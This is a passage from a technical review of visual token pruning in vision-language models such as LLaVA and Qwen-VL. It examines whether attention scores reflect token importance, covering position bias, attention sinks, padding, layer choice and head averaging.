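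The measured effect also depends on how the image is corrupted. In *Where To Look?*, the largest effect of any single token in a Qwen-2.5 model averaged 0.54 with diffusion noise and 0.80 with blur. An experimenter who uses only one kind of corruption can't tell how much of the effect comes from the missing information and how much from the corruption itself.

Blocking attention avoids strange vectors but changes how the remaining attention is distributed. In *VisiPruner*, blocking all attention from the text to the image in the first two layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B reduced the GQA score from 61.95 to 57.41, but moving all of that attention onto one arbitrary visual token gave a score of 61.98. The drop therefore doesn't show that the text reads the image in those layers. The attention had to go somewhere, but it hardly mattered which patch received it. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in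 Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that blocking a path reveals whether performance suffers without it, but not whether the model normally uses it. It therefore also swaps in vectors from a run on a different image, which are at least vectors that the model really produces.

Redundancy can make useful tokens look unimportant when they are removed one at a time. Kim and colleagues found that in 80% of cases, no single attention head in LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for more than 5% of the image's effect on the answer, possibly because other heads made up for the missing one. They also had to disable far more heads to destroy the answer's score than they had to keep to preserve most of it. If visual tokens behave similarly, attention scores may sometimes be right when they disagree with a ranking of tokens by the effect of removing each one.

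Most of the papers that criticise attention scores also propose an alternative method. Zheng and colleagues measure scores against the quantity that CAPruner is designed to estimate. CAPruner's score uses the same target word as the test, and its correction comes from other VQAv2 questions. Attention has neither advantage, but nor does ZOO-Prune, which still reached 0.57, so the design of the test doesn't explain attention's low result. More seriously, researchers proposing an alternative have little reason to search for the layer, heads and text tokens that would show attention at its best. Kim and colleagues' result in favour of attention scores for tokens is more credible because they were not proposing a pruning method and, elsewhere in the same paper, they argue against judging heads by their attention.

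### Reconciling 0.25 and 0.70

The two correlations may not conflict as much as they seem. Kim and colleagues used Pearson's correlation, which is calculated from the actual values, so a few extreme ones can make it high. Zheng and colleagues used a rank correlation, which gives every token's rank equal weight. Suppose that ten of 576 tokens have an attention score of 10 and a contribution of 10, in arbitrary units, while the other tokens have unrelated random values between 0 and 1 for both. Pearson's correlation is then about 0.95 and Spearman's about 0.05. Attention scores in this example identify the ten tokens that contribute most but don't help rank the others.

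Something milder could explain the real results, but the experiments differ in several other ways. Kim and colleagues asked only for the main object, used only images the model had answered correctly about, weighted the attention map, and replaced groups of tokens with averages. Zheng and colleagues asked varied questions, took a plain average of the attention, and replaced single tokens with zero vectors. To find out which difference matters most, someone would have to change them one at a time.

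Averaging over heads and layers may also discard information that the attention weights contain. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) tested this on text, using the steps that Llama 3.1 8B writes when solving school mathematics problems. For each token in these steps, the paper recorded the average attention from later tokens in every head of every layer. It then trained a small network to predict from these numbers how likely the model would find the remaining text if that token were deleted. After training on only 200 problems, the network's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the true values on 1,000 new problems.

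This is far higher than any figure for a plain average over heads, but it is again a Pearson correlation, and tokens in a chain of reasoning may be easier to rank than image patches. The network also had to learn from measured deletion effects which heads to rely on. A pruning method for images could learn this in advance, but it would need attention from all the layers, so it could not reduce the computation in the first pass.

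## Position bias and attention sinks

Some errors in attention scores repeat from image to image. The scores tend to rise towards the bottom of the picture whatever it shows, and a few patches with little content can receive a large share of the attention. Because these errors are predictable, researchers have measured and partly removed them.

### Why the bottom rows score higher

LLaVA-1.5's decoder receives a sequence of visual tokens followed by the question. The top row of the image takes up positions 1 to 24 in that sequence, and the bottom row positions 553 to 576. A patch in the top row is therefore 552 positions further from the question than the patch in the same column of the bottom row.

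This distance affects attention because of rotary position encoding, which rotates the queries and keys before the decoder multiplies them. The encoding groups the entries of each vector into pairs and turns pair $m$ of the token at position $i$ through an angle $i\theta_m$, with a different speed $\theta_m$ for each pair. The product of a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$ becomes

$$\sum_m r_m \cos\big((i-j)\,\theta_m + \varphi_m\big),$$

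where $r_m$ and $\varphi_m$ depend on the two vectors before rotation. If the query and key match well, the angles $\varphi_m$ are small, so at short distances the cosines are close to 1 and add up. At longer distances the pairs have turned by different amounts, some cosines are negative, and the sum tends to be smaller. The text therefore tends to give a patch near the end of the image more attention than an equally relevant patch near the start.

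Rotary encoding may not be the whole cause. Zhao and colleagues argue that language models would favour recent tokens even without it, because they learn from sequential data by predicting the next token. In *Multi-Cue Adaptive Visual Token Pruning for Large Vision-Language Models*, Luan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out that this bias suits text better than images. The beginning and end of a text often contain key information, while the key information in an image is usually near the centre.

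### How strong the bias is

In *Beyond Text-Visual Attention*, Zhang and colleagues measured attention from the final text token in LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,000 image-text pairs. They kept the top-scoring quarter of the visual tokens after layer 2 and counted how often each position was among them. Tokens nearer the end of the sequence had higher average scores and were kept more often. This bias was present from the first layer, was strongest in the early layers and weakened after the tenth.

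They also checked whether the extra attention went to patches the model needed. They kept one quarter of the sequence at a time, which in LLaVA-1.5 is a band of six rows, and averaged the results on four benchmarks. In the early layers, the model did best with patches from the middle of the image, although the last quarter received the most attention. Patches in the last quarter can attend to all the earlier ones, but evidently they don't hold enough of a summary of them that early in the decoder.

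*Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* reports the same upward trend for FastV on 8,910 samples from POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a given object is in the picture. Luan and colleagues found almost identical attention patterns when models described images and when they read text in them.

Zhao and colleagues measured the bias by fitting their curve, $\mu e^{\sigma x}$, to the average attention at each position and to how often pruning kept the token at each position. A steepness $\sigma$ of zero means there is no trend across positions. The table gives their values for four pruning methods on VQAv2 and on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions.

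| Method | Attention, VQAv2 | Survival, VQAv2 | Attention, ScienceQA | Survival, ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastV | 0.91 | 2.56 | 0.70 | 1.55 |
| PyramidDrop | 1.29 | 2.48 | 1.25 | 1.60 |
| SparseVLM | 1.37 | 2.00 | 1.44 | 1.42 |
| HiMAP | 0.99 | 2.90 | 0.80 | 2.00 |

For FastV on VQAv2, a steepness of 0.91 for attention means the last patch receives about 2.5 times as much attention as the first. A steepness of 2.56 for survival means the last patch is about 13 times as likely to be kept as the first.

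Keeping only the patches that score above a cutoff exaggerates the bias. Suppose a patch at the top of the image typically scores 1 and a patch at the bottom 2.5, and the content of a patch is equally likely to halve its score, leave it unchanged or double it. Top patches then score 0.5, 1 or 2, and bottom patches 1.25, 2.5 or 5. With a cutoff of 2.2, two thirds of the bottom patches stay and none of the top ones do, even those with the most relevant content.

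### Which tokens attend, and how to average

Dhouib and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When they averaged the attention each visual token received from all the visual tokens in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, early tokens scored higher, so pruning would remove the bottom of the image first. Late tokens scored higher when the average included only the tokens that could attend to the one being scored.

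The same attention can produce both results. For example, suppose a text token comes right after a row of five patches, all equally relevant. Every token gives 0.30 of its attention to itself, 0.10 to the token before it, then 0.09, 0.08, 0.07 and 0.06 to the tokens further back, and the rest to the system prompt.

| Patch | Total from patches | Averaged over all five patches | Averaged over patches that can attend to it | From the text token |
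|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Patch 1 receives attention from all five patches, while patch 5 receives it only from itself, so dividing every total by five favours patch 1. Dividing each total by the number of patches that can attend to that patch removes this advantage but favours patch 5, whose only attention comes from the shortest possible distance. The scores in the last column rise only because of distance, since the text token can attend to every patch and the causal mask has no effect.

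The two versions of FastV should therefore have opposite biases. The version in the paper averages attention from all other tokens, most of which are patches, so it would tend to overrate the top of the image. The released code uses only attention from the final text token, which overrates the bottom, as the measurements above show.

Dhouib and colleagues avoid both biases in their score. They average the queries of all the visual tokens, compare the result with every patch's key before applying the rotary encoding, and use no mask. This treats all patches equally, but the score doesn't depend on the question.

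Takezoe and colleagues measured attention from text and attention from patches separately in LLaVA-1.5-7B, using 1,000 image-text pairs from VQAv2. Both rose towards the end of the image, but attention from text rose much more gradually. In the example, the text column also rises less, by a factor of 1.7 compared with 2.3 for the column for patches that can attend. This is because the text token is some distance from every patch, and the assumed weights fall off slowly at those distances.

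In individual images, attention from patches consistently favoured late positions, whereas attention from text varied widely, and early patches sometimes received a lot of it. An upward average trend in text attention therefore doesn't mean the ranking is wrong for every image. These results are good evidence for leaving attention between patches out of the score.

Attention from text can also favor later patches. SparseVLM uses only attention from text, and Zhao and colleagues still measured a steepness between 1.12 and 1.52 for this bias on their four benchmarks. At those values, the last patch gets three to almost five times as much attention as the first.

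Another advantage of attention from text is that it can depend on the question. *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* tested this with a task where the model must find the right image among several and say whether it contains a certain object. With three images, FastV scored 58.3% using attention from the final text token and 55.8% using attention from the last visual token, about the same as random selection (55.6%). The margins of error are about 1.5 points, so the 2.5-point difference between the two attention sources is weak evidence at best.

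### Attention sinks in the decoder

Position bias affects how every patch ranks by attention, while an attention sink puts a single patch near the top. An attention head's weights must add up to 1, even when no token is relevant to the query. In language models, the attention then often goes to the first token of the sequence or to punctuation. The keys of these tokens score highly against almost any query, and their value vectors are close to zero.

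Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found similar tokens among the patches of an image. In a picture of a laid table, the model attended to the same irrelevant patches whether the word was "knife" or "cup". These patches had extremely large values in a few fixed entries of their vectors, the same entries that are large in the token that marks the beginning of the sequence. Kang and colleagues therefore identify sinks by the size of those entries:

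$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in D} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} x_k^2}},$$

where $x$ is the token's vector, $N$ the number of its entries and $D$ the set of sink entries, numbers 1415 and 2533 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. A token counts as a sink if $\phi$ is at least 20. With 4,096 entries per vector, that means a single entry accounts for about a tenth of the vector's squared length. In one example, $\phi$ was 5.8 for a relevant patch and over 50 for a sink, so one entry made up more than 60% of the sink's squared length.

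When Kang and colleagues blocked the text from attending to the visual sinks, performance hardly changed, but blocking the same number of random patches caused a significant drop. That drop is hard to reconcile with the small losses Chen and colleagues saw from random pruning, so the comparison may exaggerate how much sinks differ from other patches. However, direct measurement showed that the sinks' weighted value vectors were much shorter than those of other visual tokens, which also suggests that sinks contribute less.

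Sinks fall in the background slightly more often than visual tokens do overall. In Pascal-VOC, 90.5% of sinks lay outside the main object, compared with 82.9% of all visual tokens. In MS-COCO, the figures were 93.7% and 90.5%. Most of an image counts as background by this definition, so a sink's location is weak evidence that the patch is useless. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the large entries appear at layer 2, where FastV usually prunes, and persist to the last layer.

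In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied ten newer models. They defined a visual sink as a patch outside the object in question that gets at least 100 times its equal share of the attention on the image. In seven of the models, sinks held between 24% and 81% of the attention on the image at the layer where they were strongest. The sinks seem to come largely from the language model. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B use the same vision encoder with different language models, and the sinks' share was 2% in the first and 24% in the second.

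The sinks' keys all pointed in nearly the same direction as the key of the main text sink. To test whether this direction causes the attention, Zhang, Martin and colleagues gave eight random patches the text sink's key. Those patches then drew 91% to 97% of the attention on the image, compared with at most 9% when they received a random key of the same length. Earlier ways of detecting sinks, such as measuring the length of a token's vector, worked in some model families and failed in others.

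They then removed the matching component from the sinks' keys, leaving queries and values unchanged. In the four models with sinks and ordinary full attention, accuracy changed by at most three points. The freed attention went mainly to the text sink, and the object in question received no more than before. Before the change, the sinks had held 29% to 77% of the attention on the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output, which makes them a clear case of high attention with little influence.

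The sinks also hid useful information. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the patch with the most attention never lay on the object in question before the change, but it did in 47% of images afterwards. When Zhang, Martin and colleagues used the attention scores to choose a region to enlarge, the region missed the object 78% of the time with the original scores and 10% of the time with the cleaned ones.

Gemma-4 is an exception. In most of its layers, a token can attend only to a limited stretch of recent tokens. The question is too far from the text sink to reach it, and a few image patches take its place. Their value vectors have ordinary lengths and dominate the attention output in those layers, so the model does use these patches. High attention on an apparently irrelevant patch can therefore reflect real use in some models but not in others.

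Ordinary sinks probably do less harm to pruning than to attention maps, because a sink takes only one place among the retained tokens, however large its weight. Qwen3-VL-8B has about four sinks per image, so they would waste about 3% of the places if pruning keeps 128 tokens, but 40% if it keeps ten.

To make better use of the sinks' attention, Kang and colleagues moved part of it to non-sink patches. In heads that already attended mostly to non-sink patches, this raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on GQA from 62.0 to 63.5. When they did the same in every head, the model could no longer produce answers. Their procedure takes attention from text sinks as well as visual ones, so the failure doesn't show that the visual sinks were needed. In the newer models, forcing the freed attention onto the image did not change accuracy.

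### Background tokens in the vision encoder

Something similar happens in vision encoders. Darcet and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Takezoe and colleagues, found that patches in uniform background areas can develop unusually long vectors that gather information about the whole image and lose detail about their own location. Darcet and colleagues added extra tokens, called registers, to hold this information. Registers draw attention away from the patches but can become sinks themselves, as *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) points out.

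These tokens are a problem for scores based on the class token. Takezoe and colleagues used a segmentation tool to separate the foreground of each image from the background, then pruned LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual tokens in several ways and averaged the results over five benchmarks. Keeping random patches from the foreground worked about as well as keeping patches selected from the whole image by class-token attention. Selecting by class-token attention worked consistently better when restricted to the foreground, especially when few tokens remained.

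Random foreground selection is a stronger baseline than it sounds, because the segmentation tool has already found the objects. The improvement from restricting class-token selection to the foreground is more informative, because it shows that some background patches get high class-token scores even though the model doesn't need them. Zhang and colleagues had praised class-token attention for being concentrated, with the top 20% of patches receiving about 80% of it, and had taken the flatter attention from the final text token as a sign that it couldn't pick out the important patches. But sinks also produce concentrated attention, so concentration alone doesn't show that the highest-scoring patches are important.

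However, removing every such background token could be a mistake. In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) found three to five visual tokens per image in LLaVA-1.5-7B whose vectors were unusually long in the vision encoder. During answering, the decoder gave each of them about seven times as much attention as an ordinary patch. When the researchers took such tokens from pictures of cats and passed them through the decoder in isolation, its output stage linked them strongly to the word "cat".

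Luo and colleagues then ran the model with only the long-vector tokens and with only the others. The long-vector tokens alone gave strong results on questions about a simple image as a whole, but removing them improved performance on questions about details in complex images. So their high attention matches their usefulness for some questions but not others. These tokens also had large values in different vector entries from the sinks that arise in the decoder, and Luo and colleagues warn that earlier work may have confused the two.

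Researchers disagree about how much attention the encoder's background tokens get in the decoder. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that the language model largely ignores them and that its visual sinks arise separately. Those sinks already look nearly the same across images when they enter the decoder, before they attract attention. If so, one could predict at least some sinks without computing any attention.

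### Padding

LLaVA-1.5's encoder needs a square image, so padding a 4:3 photograph makes a quarter of the square padding, or 144 of the 576 visual tokens. If those tokens get high attention scores, a pruning method that keeps the 128 highest-scoring tokens can end up keeping only padding.

Zhao and colleagues found that FastV often keeps padding tokens, which had abnormally large values in certain entries of their vectors, as sinks do. In one of their examples, SparseVLM kept padding near the bottom of the image and dropped the patches showing the digits 2, 3 and 4 on a ruler, and the model answered incorrectly.

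The content of the padding made little difference. With 128 tokens kept, FastV's average on VQAv2, GQA and TextVQA was 62.0 when the borders had the image's mean colour or a constant colour, 62.2 with random values and 62.3 with a mirror image of the picture's edge. Setting the scores of padding tokens to zero raised the average to 64.2. Mirrored borders moved the sinks from the padding to the background of the picture, but a mirrored patch adds no new information if the method keeps it. Zeroing the scores of padding tokens does nothing for models that process images in their original shape, because they use no padding.

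### What the corrections gained

Zhao and colleagues ran the largest comparison of corrections. They applied them to FastV in LLaVA-1.5-7B, keeping 128 tokens, and averaged the results over ten benchmarks.

| Scores used for pruning | Average |
|---|---|
| Original attention | 59.6 |
| Computed without rotary encoding | 58.4 |
| Divided by the raw average at each position | 59.8 |
| Divided by the fitted curve | 61.7 |
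| Divided by the fitted curve, padding set to zero | 62.5 |
| No pruning | 63.1 |

With both corrections, FastV recovered 2.9 of the 3.5 points it had lost to pruning. The other five methods gained between 0.4 points (SparseVLM and TokenCarve) and 2.4 points (HiMAP), and the methods that had started out worst gained the most.

The two corrections overlap. The position correction alone added 2.0 points to FastV's average across VQAv2, GQA and TextVQA, and zeroing the padding alone added 2.2, but together they added only 2.6. In a landscape photograph, some of the padding is at the very bottom, so dividing by the curve already lowers its attention score. Part of the measured position bias may therefore be attention to padding.

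In this test, removing rotary encoding lowered the score on VQAv2 from 73.2 to 69.7 but raised it on POPE from 72.0 to 73.9. Zhang and colleagues had seen improvements on every benchmark they tried, though pruning still did worse than random selection on some of them. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues gave all the visual tokens the same position instead of leaving out the rotation. The decoder learned its queries and keys with rotation in place, so their dot products may be less meaningful without it. *Vision Token Pruning via Query-Vision Interaction Decomposition* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing the representations of the question and the patches directly, without attention scores.

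A single correction curve doesn't fit all images equally well. On VQAv2, Zhao and colleagues' correction reduced the slope of FastV's survival rates from 2.56 to -0.10, which is nearly flat. On ScienceQA, the slope went from 1.55 to -0.47, so patches at the top became more likely to be kept than those at the bottom. The correction also overshot there for the other three methods. FastV's original bias was weaker on ScienceQA than on VQAv2, which suggests that the bias depends partly on what the images show.

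Spreading the retained tokens over the image also helps. *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* tested a version of FastV that divides the sequence into windows and keeps a fixed number of top-scoring patches from each. This raised performance from 78.2% to 87.2% of the full-token level with 64 tokens, and from 89.8% to 93.2% with 144. But random selection reached 89.1% and 95.0%, so choosing by attention within each window had no overall benefit over random selection.

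The results on TextVQA are some evidence that Zhao and colleagues' correction does more than spread the tokens out. Forcing an even spread lowered FastV's TextVQA score from 53.6 to 50.8 with 144 tokens, presumably because the text to be read is often in one small area. Dividing the attention scores by the fitted curve raised it from 56.9 to 57.7 with 128 tokens. The two papers' setups differ, but the correction seems to preserve some information about where the text is. Neither result shows how closely the corrected scores match each token's influence.

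Luan and colleagues multiply the attention scores by a bell-shaped mask that peaks at the centre of the image. The mask counteracts the preference for the bottom rows but introduces a preference for the centre, regardless of content. It should help with photographs of a central subject and could hurt when the answer is at the edge of a page.

Wang and colleagues tested PosPrune's subtraction step by adding it to the rest of the method, with 72 tokens kept. The score rose from 1,746 to 1,792 on MME, a broad test of perception and reasoning, and from 67.8 to 68.2 on ScienceQA. The images used to fit the correction came from MME, so the smaller gain on ScienceQA better indicates how the correction works on new data. A cubic polynomial gave the best result on MME, while a fifth-degree one scored 1,663, worse than no correction, because it fitted the content of the sample images as well as the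 bias.

Corrections help most when pruning is early and severe. On TextVQA, Zhao and colleagues' method added 2.0 points to FastV's score when FastV kept 64 tokens after layer 2, but only 0.6 when it kept 256. With 128 tokens kept, the method added 1.3 points when FastV pruned at layer 1 and 0.1 when it pruned at layer 16.

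## Which layer, and which moment in the answer

Position corrections may help less at layer 16 than at layer 1 because attention from the text is already a better guide to which visual tokens the model relies on in the middle of the decoder. Several groups have tested this by taking scores from one layer after another. Others have asked whether scores taken at one point in the answer can be used for all of it.

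### Attention at different depths

In *When Text Matters*, Kang and colleagues compared attention with an ablation at every depth of the decoder. They took 300 images from each of four question-answering benchmarks, which cover text in photographs, charts, infographics and science diagrams, and used two questions per image. They divided each image into eight regions, masked one region at a time in all decoder layers, and measured the harm as

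$$h_r = \mathcal{L}(R_r) - \mathcal{L}(\varnothing),$$

where $\mathcal{L}(R_r)$ is the average negative log-probability per token of the correct answer with region $r$ masked, and $\mathcal{L}(\varnothing)$ is the same quantity with nothing masked. A large $h_r$ means that the model needed the region. For each question and layer, they then computed Spearman's correlation between the ranking of regions by harm and the ranking by attention from the text.

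This correlation could be high for an uninteresting reason. Attention might go to prominent objects and lettering whatever the question is, and those regions matter for most questions. Kang and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with the attention from the other question about the same image, and subtracted the result:

$$\Delta\rho = \rho_{\text{match}} - \rho_{\text{swap}}.$$

Suppose a street scene has four regions, and one question is about a sign and the other about a bus. Ranked by how much masking them harms the answer, the regions are sign, bus, shop window, road for the first question and bus, sign, shop window, road for the second. If attention follows the first order for both questions, the correlations are 1 and 0.8, with an average of 0.9. Swapping the questions leaves that average unchanged, so $\Delta\rho$ is 0. If attention follows each question's own order, the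 matched correlation is 1, the swapped one is 0.8 and $\Delta\rho$ is 0.2. When both questions depend on nearly the same regions, $\Delta\rho$ is small even if attention matches the masking order perfectly.

The matched correlation and $\Delta\rho$ were weak in the early layers and much stronger at intermediate depths. This test is easier for attention than the one by Zheng and colleagues, because masking a whole region removes many duplicate patches at once and there are only eight regions to rank. The result is good evidence that attention in the middle layers is highest in the right part of the image, but the test doesn't check whether attention ranks the patches within that part correctly.

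Takezoe and colleagues kept the pruning step fixed and changed only the layer that supplied the scores. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B with all its tokens and recorded the attention in one layer, then used those scores in a second run to remove 90% of the visual tokens at layer 2. Attention from the final text token and attention averaged over all the text tokens did best at almost every layer. With scores from layer 8 onwards, the model kept over 95% of its full-token performance on five benchmarks. Performance was stable with scores from the middle layers and fell considerably with scores from the deep ones.

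Every run in this sweep deleted tokens at layer 2, so early deletion does little damage if the scores are good. The sweep's setting leaves an average of about 90 visual tokens per layer. In the same paper, FastV kept only 82% of performance with an average of 128, though on a partly different set of benchmarks. Much of FastV's loss therefore seems to come from using scores from too early a layer. In Takezoe and colleagues' heat maps, the text attends mostly to uninformative regions in both shallow and deep layers, while in the middle layers individual words attend to the regions they describe.

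Other models show a similar pattern. *CAR* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of the text's attention that goes to the image is highest in layers 13 to 19. Pruning lowers the share in those layers to 51–64% of its normal value, so a method that prunes in stages takes its later scores from a model that attends to the image less than usual. *When Attention Collapses* (2026) describes the decoder's earlier layers as gathering context broadly and its deeper layers as concentrating on the task.

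The choice of layer also matters in the vision encoder. *When Attention Collapses* reports that patches with similar features receive increasingly similar scores in deeper layers, so selecting the top-scoring patches tends to keep several near-copies of the same thing. With InternVL3.5-8B, *CAR* got its best results on questions about charts and text in images when it used scores from intermediate encoder layers. Scores from the final layer gave the worst results because a few sinks absorb most of that layer's attention.

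### When to prune

Kang and colleagues also varied the layer at which their two-step method makes its final selection, which here keeps 20% of the visual tokens. They held the total amount of visual processing constant, so the first cut had to leave fewer candidates when the final selection came later. The table gives the average over three models with 36 layers each. The candidate numbers follow from their budget formula for an image with 1,000 visual tokens.

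| Layers before the final selection | Candidates | Final tokens | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (a quarter) | 520 | 200 | 84.9% |
| 18 (half) | 360 | 200 | 92.8% |
| 22 (highest $\Delta\rho$) | 331 | 200 | 91.8% |
| 27 (three quarters) | 307 | 200 | 90.7% |

At a quarter depth, text-based selection had the most candidates but still gave the worst result. Some of the loss may come from running the remaining 27 layers with only 200 tokens, although Takezoe and colleagues' sweep suggests that this does less harm than poor scores. Layer 22 had the highest $\Delta\rho$ but recovered less than layer 18, probably because fewer candidates reached it.

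To isolate the value of the text's attention, Kang and colleagues compared two versions that process the same number of tokens in every layer. One makes the final selection using the encoder's original ranking, and the other uses attention from the text at the midpoint. Selecting tokens by the text's attention recovered 9 to 18 percentage points more on questions about infographics, but only 0.1 to 3.8 points more on MMStar, a general benchmark.

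Depending on the task and model, 39% to 45% of the final tokens came from the reserve, the candidates that the encoder had ranked too low for the final set. The reserve makes up 44% of all candidates, so attention from the text picked these tokens about as often as chance would. Among the patches that pass the first cut, the encoder's ranking seems to barely predict which ones the text will attend to.

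In *Rethinking Visual Token Reduction in LVLMs Under Cross-Modal Misalignment*, Xu, Wang and colleagues reproduced PyramidDrop in LLaVA-1.5-7B and replaced its text-based scores with the attention between image tokens, keeping the same pruning layers and retention rates. The image-only scores did better on all four benchmarks with an average of 192 tokens, and the gap generally widened with 128 and 64. Takezoe and colleagues had found the opposite in the same model, and the two studies share two benchmarks.

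Xu and colleagues argue that text and image representations become entangled as they pass through the decoder, so the final text token no longer provides a purely textual query. If that were the main problem, text-based attention scores should get steadily worse with depth, but in the other experiments they improve up to the middle layers. Staged pruning may be a better explanation. Xu and colleagues' examples cut patches at layer 2, where text-based scores favour the bottom of the image, and a patch removed there can't return when the scores improve. Takezoe and colleagues avoided this by taking all their scores from a complete run.

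### Variation between questions

Even if the middle layers are best on average, the best layer may differ from one question to the next. In *Learning to Predict Middle-Layer Attention in MLLMs for Visual Token Pruning*, Sun, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied 500 pairs of questions, with each pair asking about different objects in the same image. In one example, attention at layer 7 ranked the visual tokens nearly the same way for a question about a boat and one about grass. The two rankings had diverged by layer 14, but the difference faded again in later layers.

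For each question, Sun and colleagues identified the layer whose attention was most concentrated inside the box around the relevant object. Layer 14, the best single layer to use for every question, was the most concentrated layer for only 22.8% of them, and on average the two were 4.6 layers apart. The 128 highest-scoring tokens in layer 14 covered 61.3% of the object, compared with 66.2% when they used the most concentrated layer for each question.

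Some of this variation is probably noise. If ten middle layers were equally good, small random differences would still make a different one come first each time. The box also marks where a person would look, so comparing attention with it tests whether the scores look plausible, not whether those tokens influenced the answer.

Sun and colleagues can predict part of the variation, however. They run the model with the real question and again with "What is shown in this image?", and compare the two attention maps in every layer. They then choose the layer

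$$l^* = \arg\max_l D_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(p^l,\, p^l_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $p^l$ and $p^l_{\text{ref}}$ are the layer's distributions of attention over the image for the real and the generic question, and $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The idea is close to Kang and colleagues' swapped-question control, but it needs no masking. It found the top layer for 47.8% of the questions.

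When Sun and colleagues kept 11.1% of the visual tokens, choosing the layer for each question preserved 97.3% of full performance in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 98.7% in LLaVA-NeXT-7B. The best fixed layers did 0.75 and 0.99 points worse, respectively. A sensible middle layer is therefore good enough for most purposes, at least on these benchmarks.

### Predicting the middle layers

Waiting until the middle layers to drop visual tokens requires more computation. If LLaVA-1.5-7B drops 90% of its visual tokens after layer 16 instead of layer 2, its 32 layers process 317 visual tokens on average instead of about 90.

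Instead of making a first cut without the question, as Kang and colleagues and Takezoe and colleagues do, Sun and colleagues train a small network to predict the middle-layer attention before the decoder starts. Their method, MAP, works as follows:

1. For each training example, it runs the full model and picks the layer $l^*$ as above.
2. The small network receives the visual tokens and the question's word vectors as they enter the decoder. It computes queries from the words and keys from the visual tokens, and learns to reproduce the attention in layer $l^*$. The vision-language model itself doesn't change.
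3. When the model is in use, the network predicts an attention score $\hat p_i$ for each visual token. MAP keeps the tokens with the highest scores as a starting set.
4. It then adds tokens one at a time. Each time, it chooses the token with the largest product of $\hat p_i$ and the length of the part of its vector that the tokens already chosen can't reproduce.
5. Only the chosen tokens enter the first decoder layer.

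The product in step 4 penalises duplicates. Suppose a patch has a predicted attention of 0.02 but nearly matches a patch already chosen, so the new part of its vector has length 0.1 and its product is 0.002. A patch with a predicted attention of 0.005 and a new part of length 0.8 scores 0.004, so it is chosen first.

On LLaVA-NeXT-7B, MAP kept 160 of 2,880 visual tokens and preserved 97.5% of the model's performance on ten benchmarks. The decoder's first pass took 30 milliseconds instead of 225, and the whole run took 90 instead of 278. MAP doesn't read attention weights from the decoder while the model is answering, so it also works with FlashAttention.

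Diversity accounts for only a small part of MAP's accuracy. In LLaVA-1.5-7B with 64 tokens, predicted attention alone preserved 96.9% of performance on six benchmarks, and adding the diversity step raised this to 97.4%. Real attention from the layer chosen for each question preserved 97.3%, also with 64 tokens and no diversity step, so predicting the attention instead of measuring it lowered the result by about 0.4 points.

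This result complicates Kang and colleagues' explanation that early attention is poor because the decoder hasn't processed the text and image together for long enough. A small network can usefully approximate the later attention from the decoder's input alone, so much of the necessary information must already be in that input, even though the attention weights in the first layers don't reflect it.

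The choice of layer for training also had only a small effect. Networks trained on layers 11, 14 and 24 preserved 96.6%, 96.4% and 96.5% of performance, against 97.4% for networks trained on the layer chosen for each question. Averaging the attention of the two to sixteen highest-ranked layers preserved between 96.3% and 96.9%, so averaging was no better than using a good single layer.

### What averaging over heads hides

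Averaging across the heads within a layer hides information in a similar way. In E2S-Pruner, Qian and colleagues first convert each head's attention to a patch into a support score $p_h$ between 0 and 1. A patch that receives the average amount of attention gets 0.5, and one that receives ten times the average gets 0.91. Suppose four heads give a patch scores of 0.91, 0.83, 0.08 and 0.12. The mean is 0.485, about the same as for a patch that receives average attention from every head, even though two heads attend to this patch strongly.

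To tell such cases apart, Qian and colleagues compute a reliability for each patch,

$$\rho = \frac{2}{H}\Big|\sum_h \big(p_h - \tfrac12\big)\Big| \cdot \Big(1 - \frac{2}{H}\sum_h |p_h - \bar p|\Big),$$

where $H$ is the number of heads and $\bar p$ the average score. The first factor is large when the heads lean clearly one way, and the second when they agree. The first patch has a reliability of 0.73 and the second 0.007.

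The method then divides the evidence about each patch into three parts: $\rho \bar p$ for "important", $\rho(1-\bar p)$ for "unimportant" and $1-\rho$ for "uncertain". At the first pruning layer, a patch's priority is everything except the "unimportant" part, which is

$$1 - \rho\,(1-\bar p).$$

This gives the first patch a priority of 0.91 and the second 0.996, so the patch with mixed attention across the heads ranks above the one that gets high attention from all four. A patch with exactly average attention in every head has a reliability of 0 and gets the highest possible priority, 1. The formula is good at removing patches that get little attention from any head, but it doesn't put the most important patches first. At later pruning layers, the method combines the new evidence with evidence from earlier ones and gives extra protection to patches for which the evidence differs between layers.

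In Qian and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, with an average of 128 visual tokens, plain attention preserved 92.9% of performance on four benchmarks. The full method preserved 97.7%, or 95.8% without the reliability term. Being cautious about disagreement evidently helps, but perhaps because it keeps doubtful patches rather than because it measures importance better. The full method's peak memory use was also about 21% higher than without any pruning.

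Agreement between heads isn't the same as influence either, because the reliability formula counts every head equally, however little it affects the answer.

### Shifts during the answer

All the scores so far are computed just before the model generates the first word of its answer. Those scores may be enough for a one-word reply, but a model that solves a geometry problem step by step may need the angles first, then the side lengths, and finally the list of answer options.

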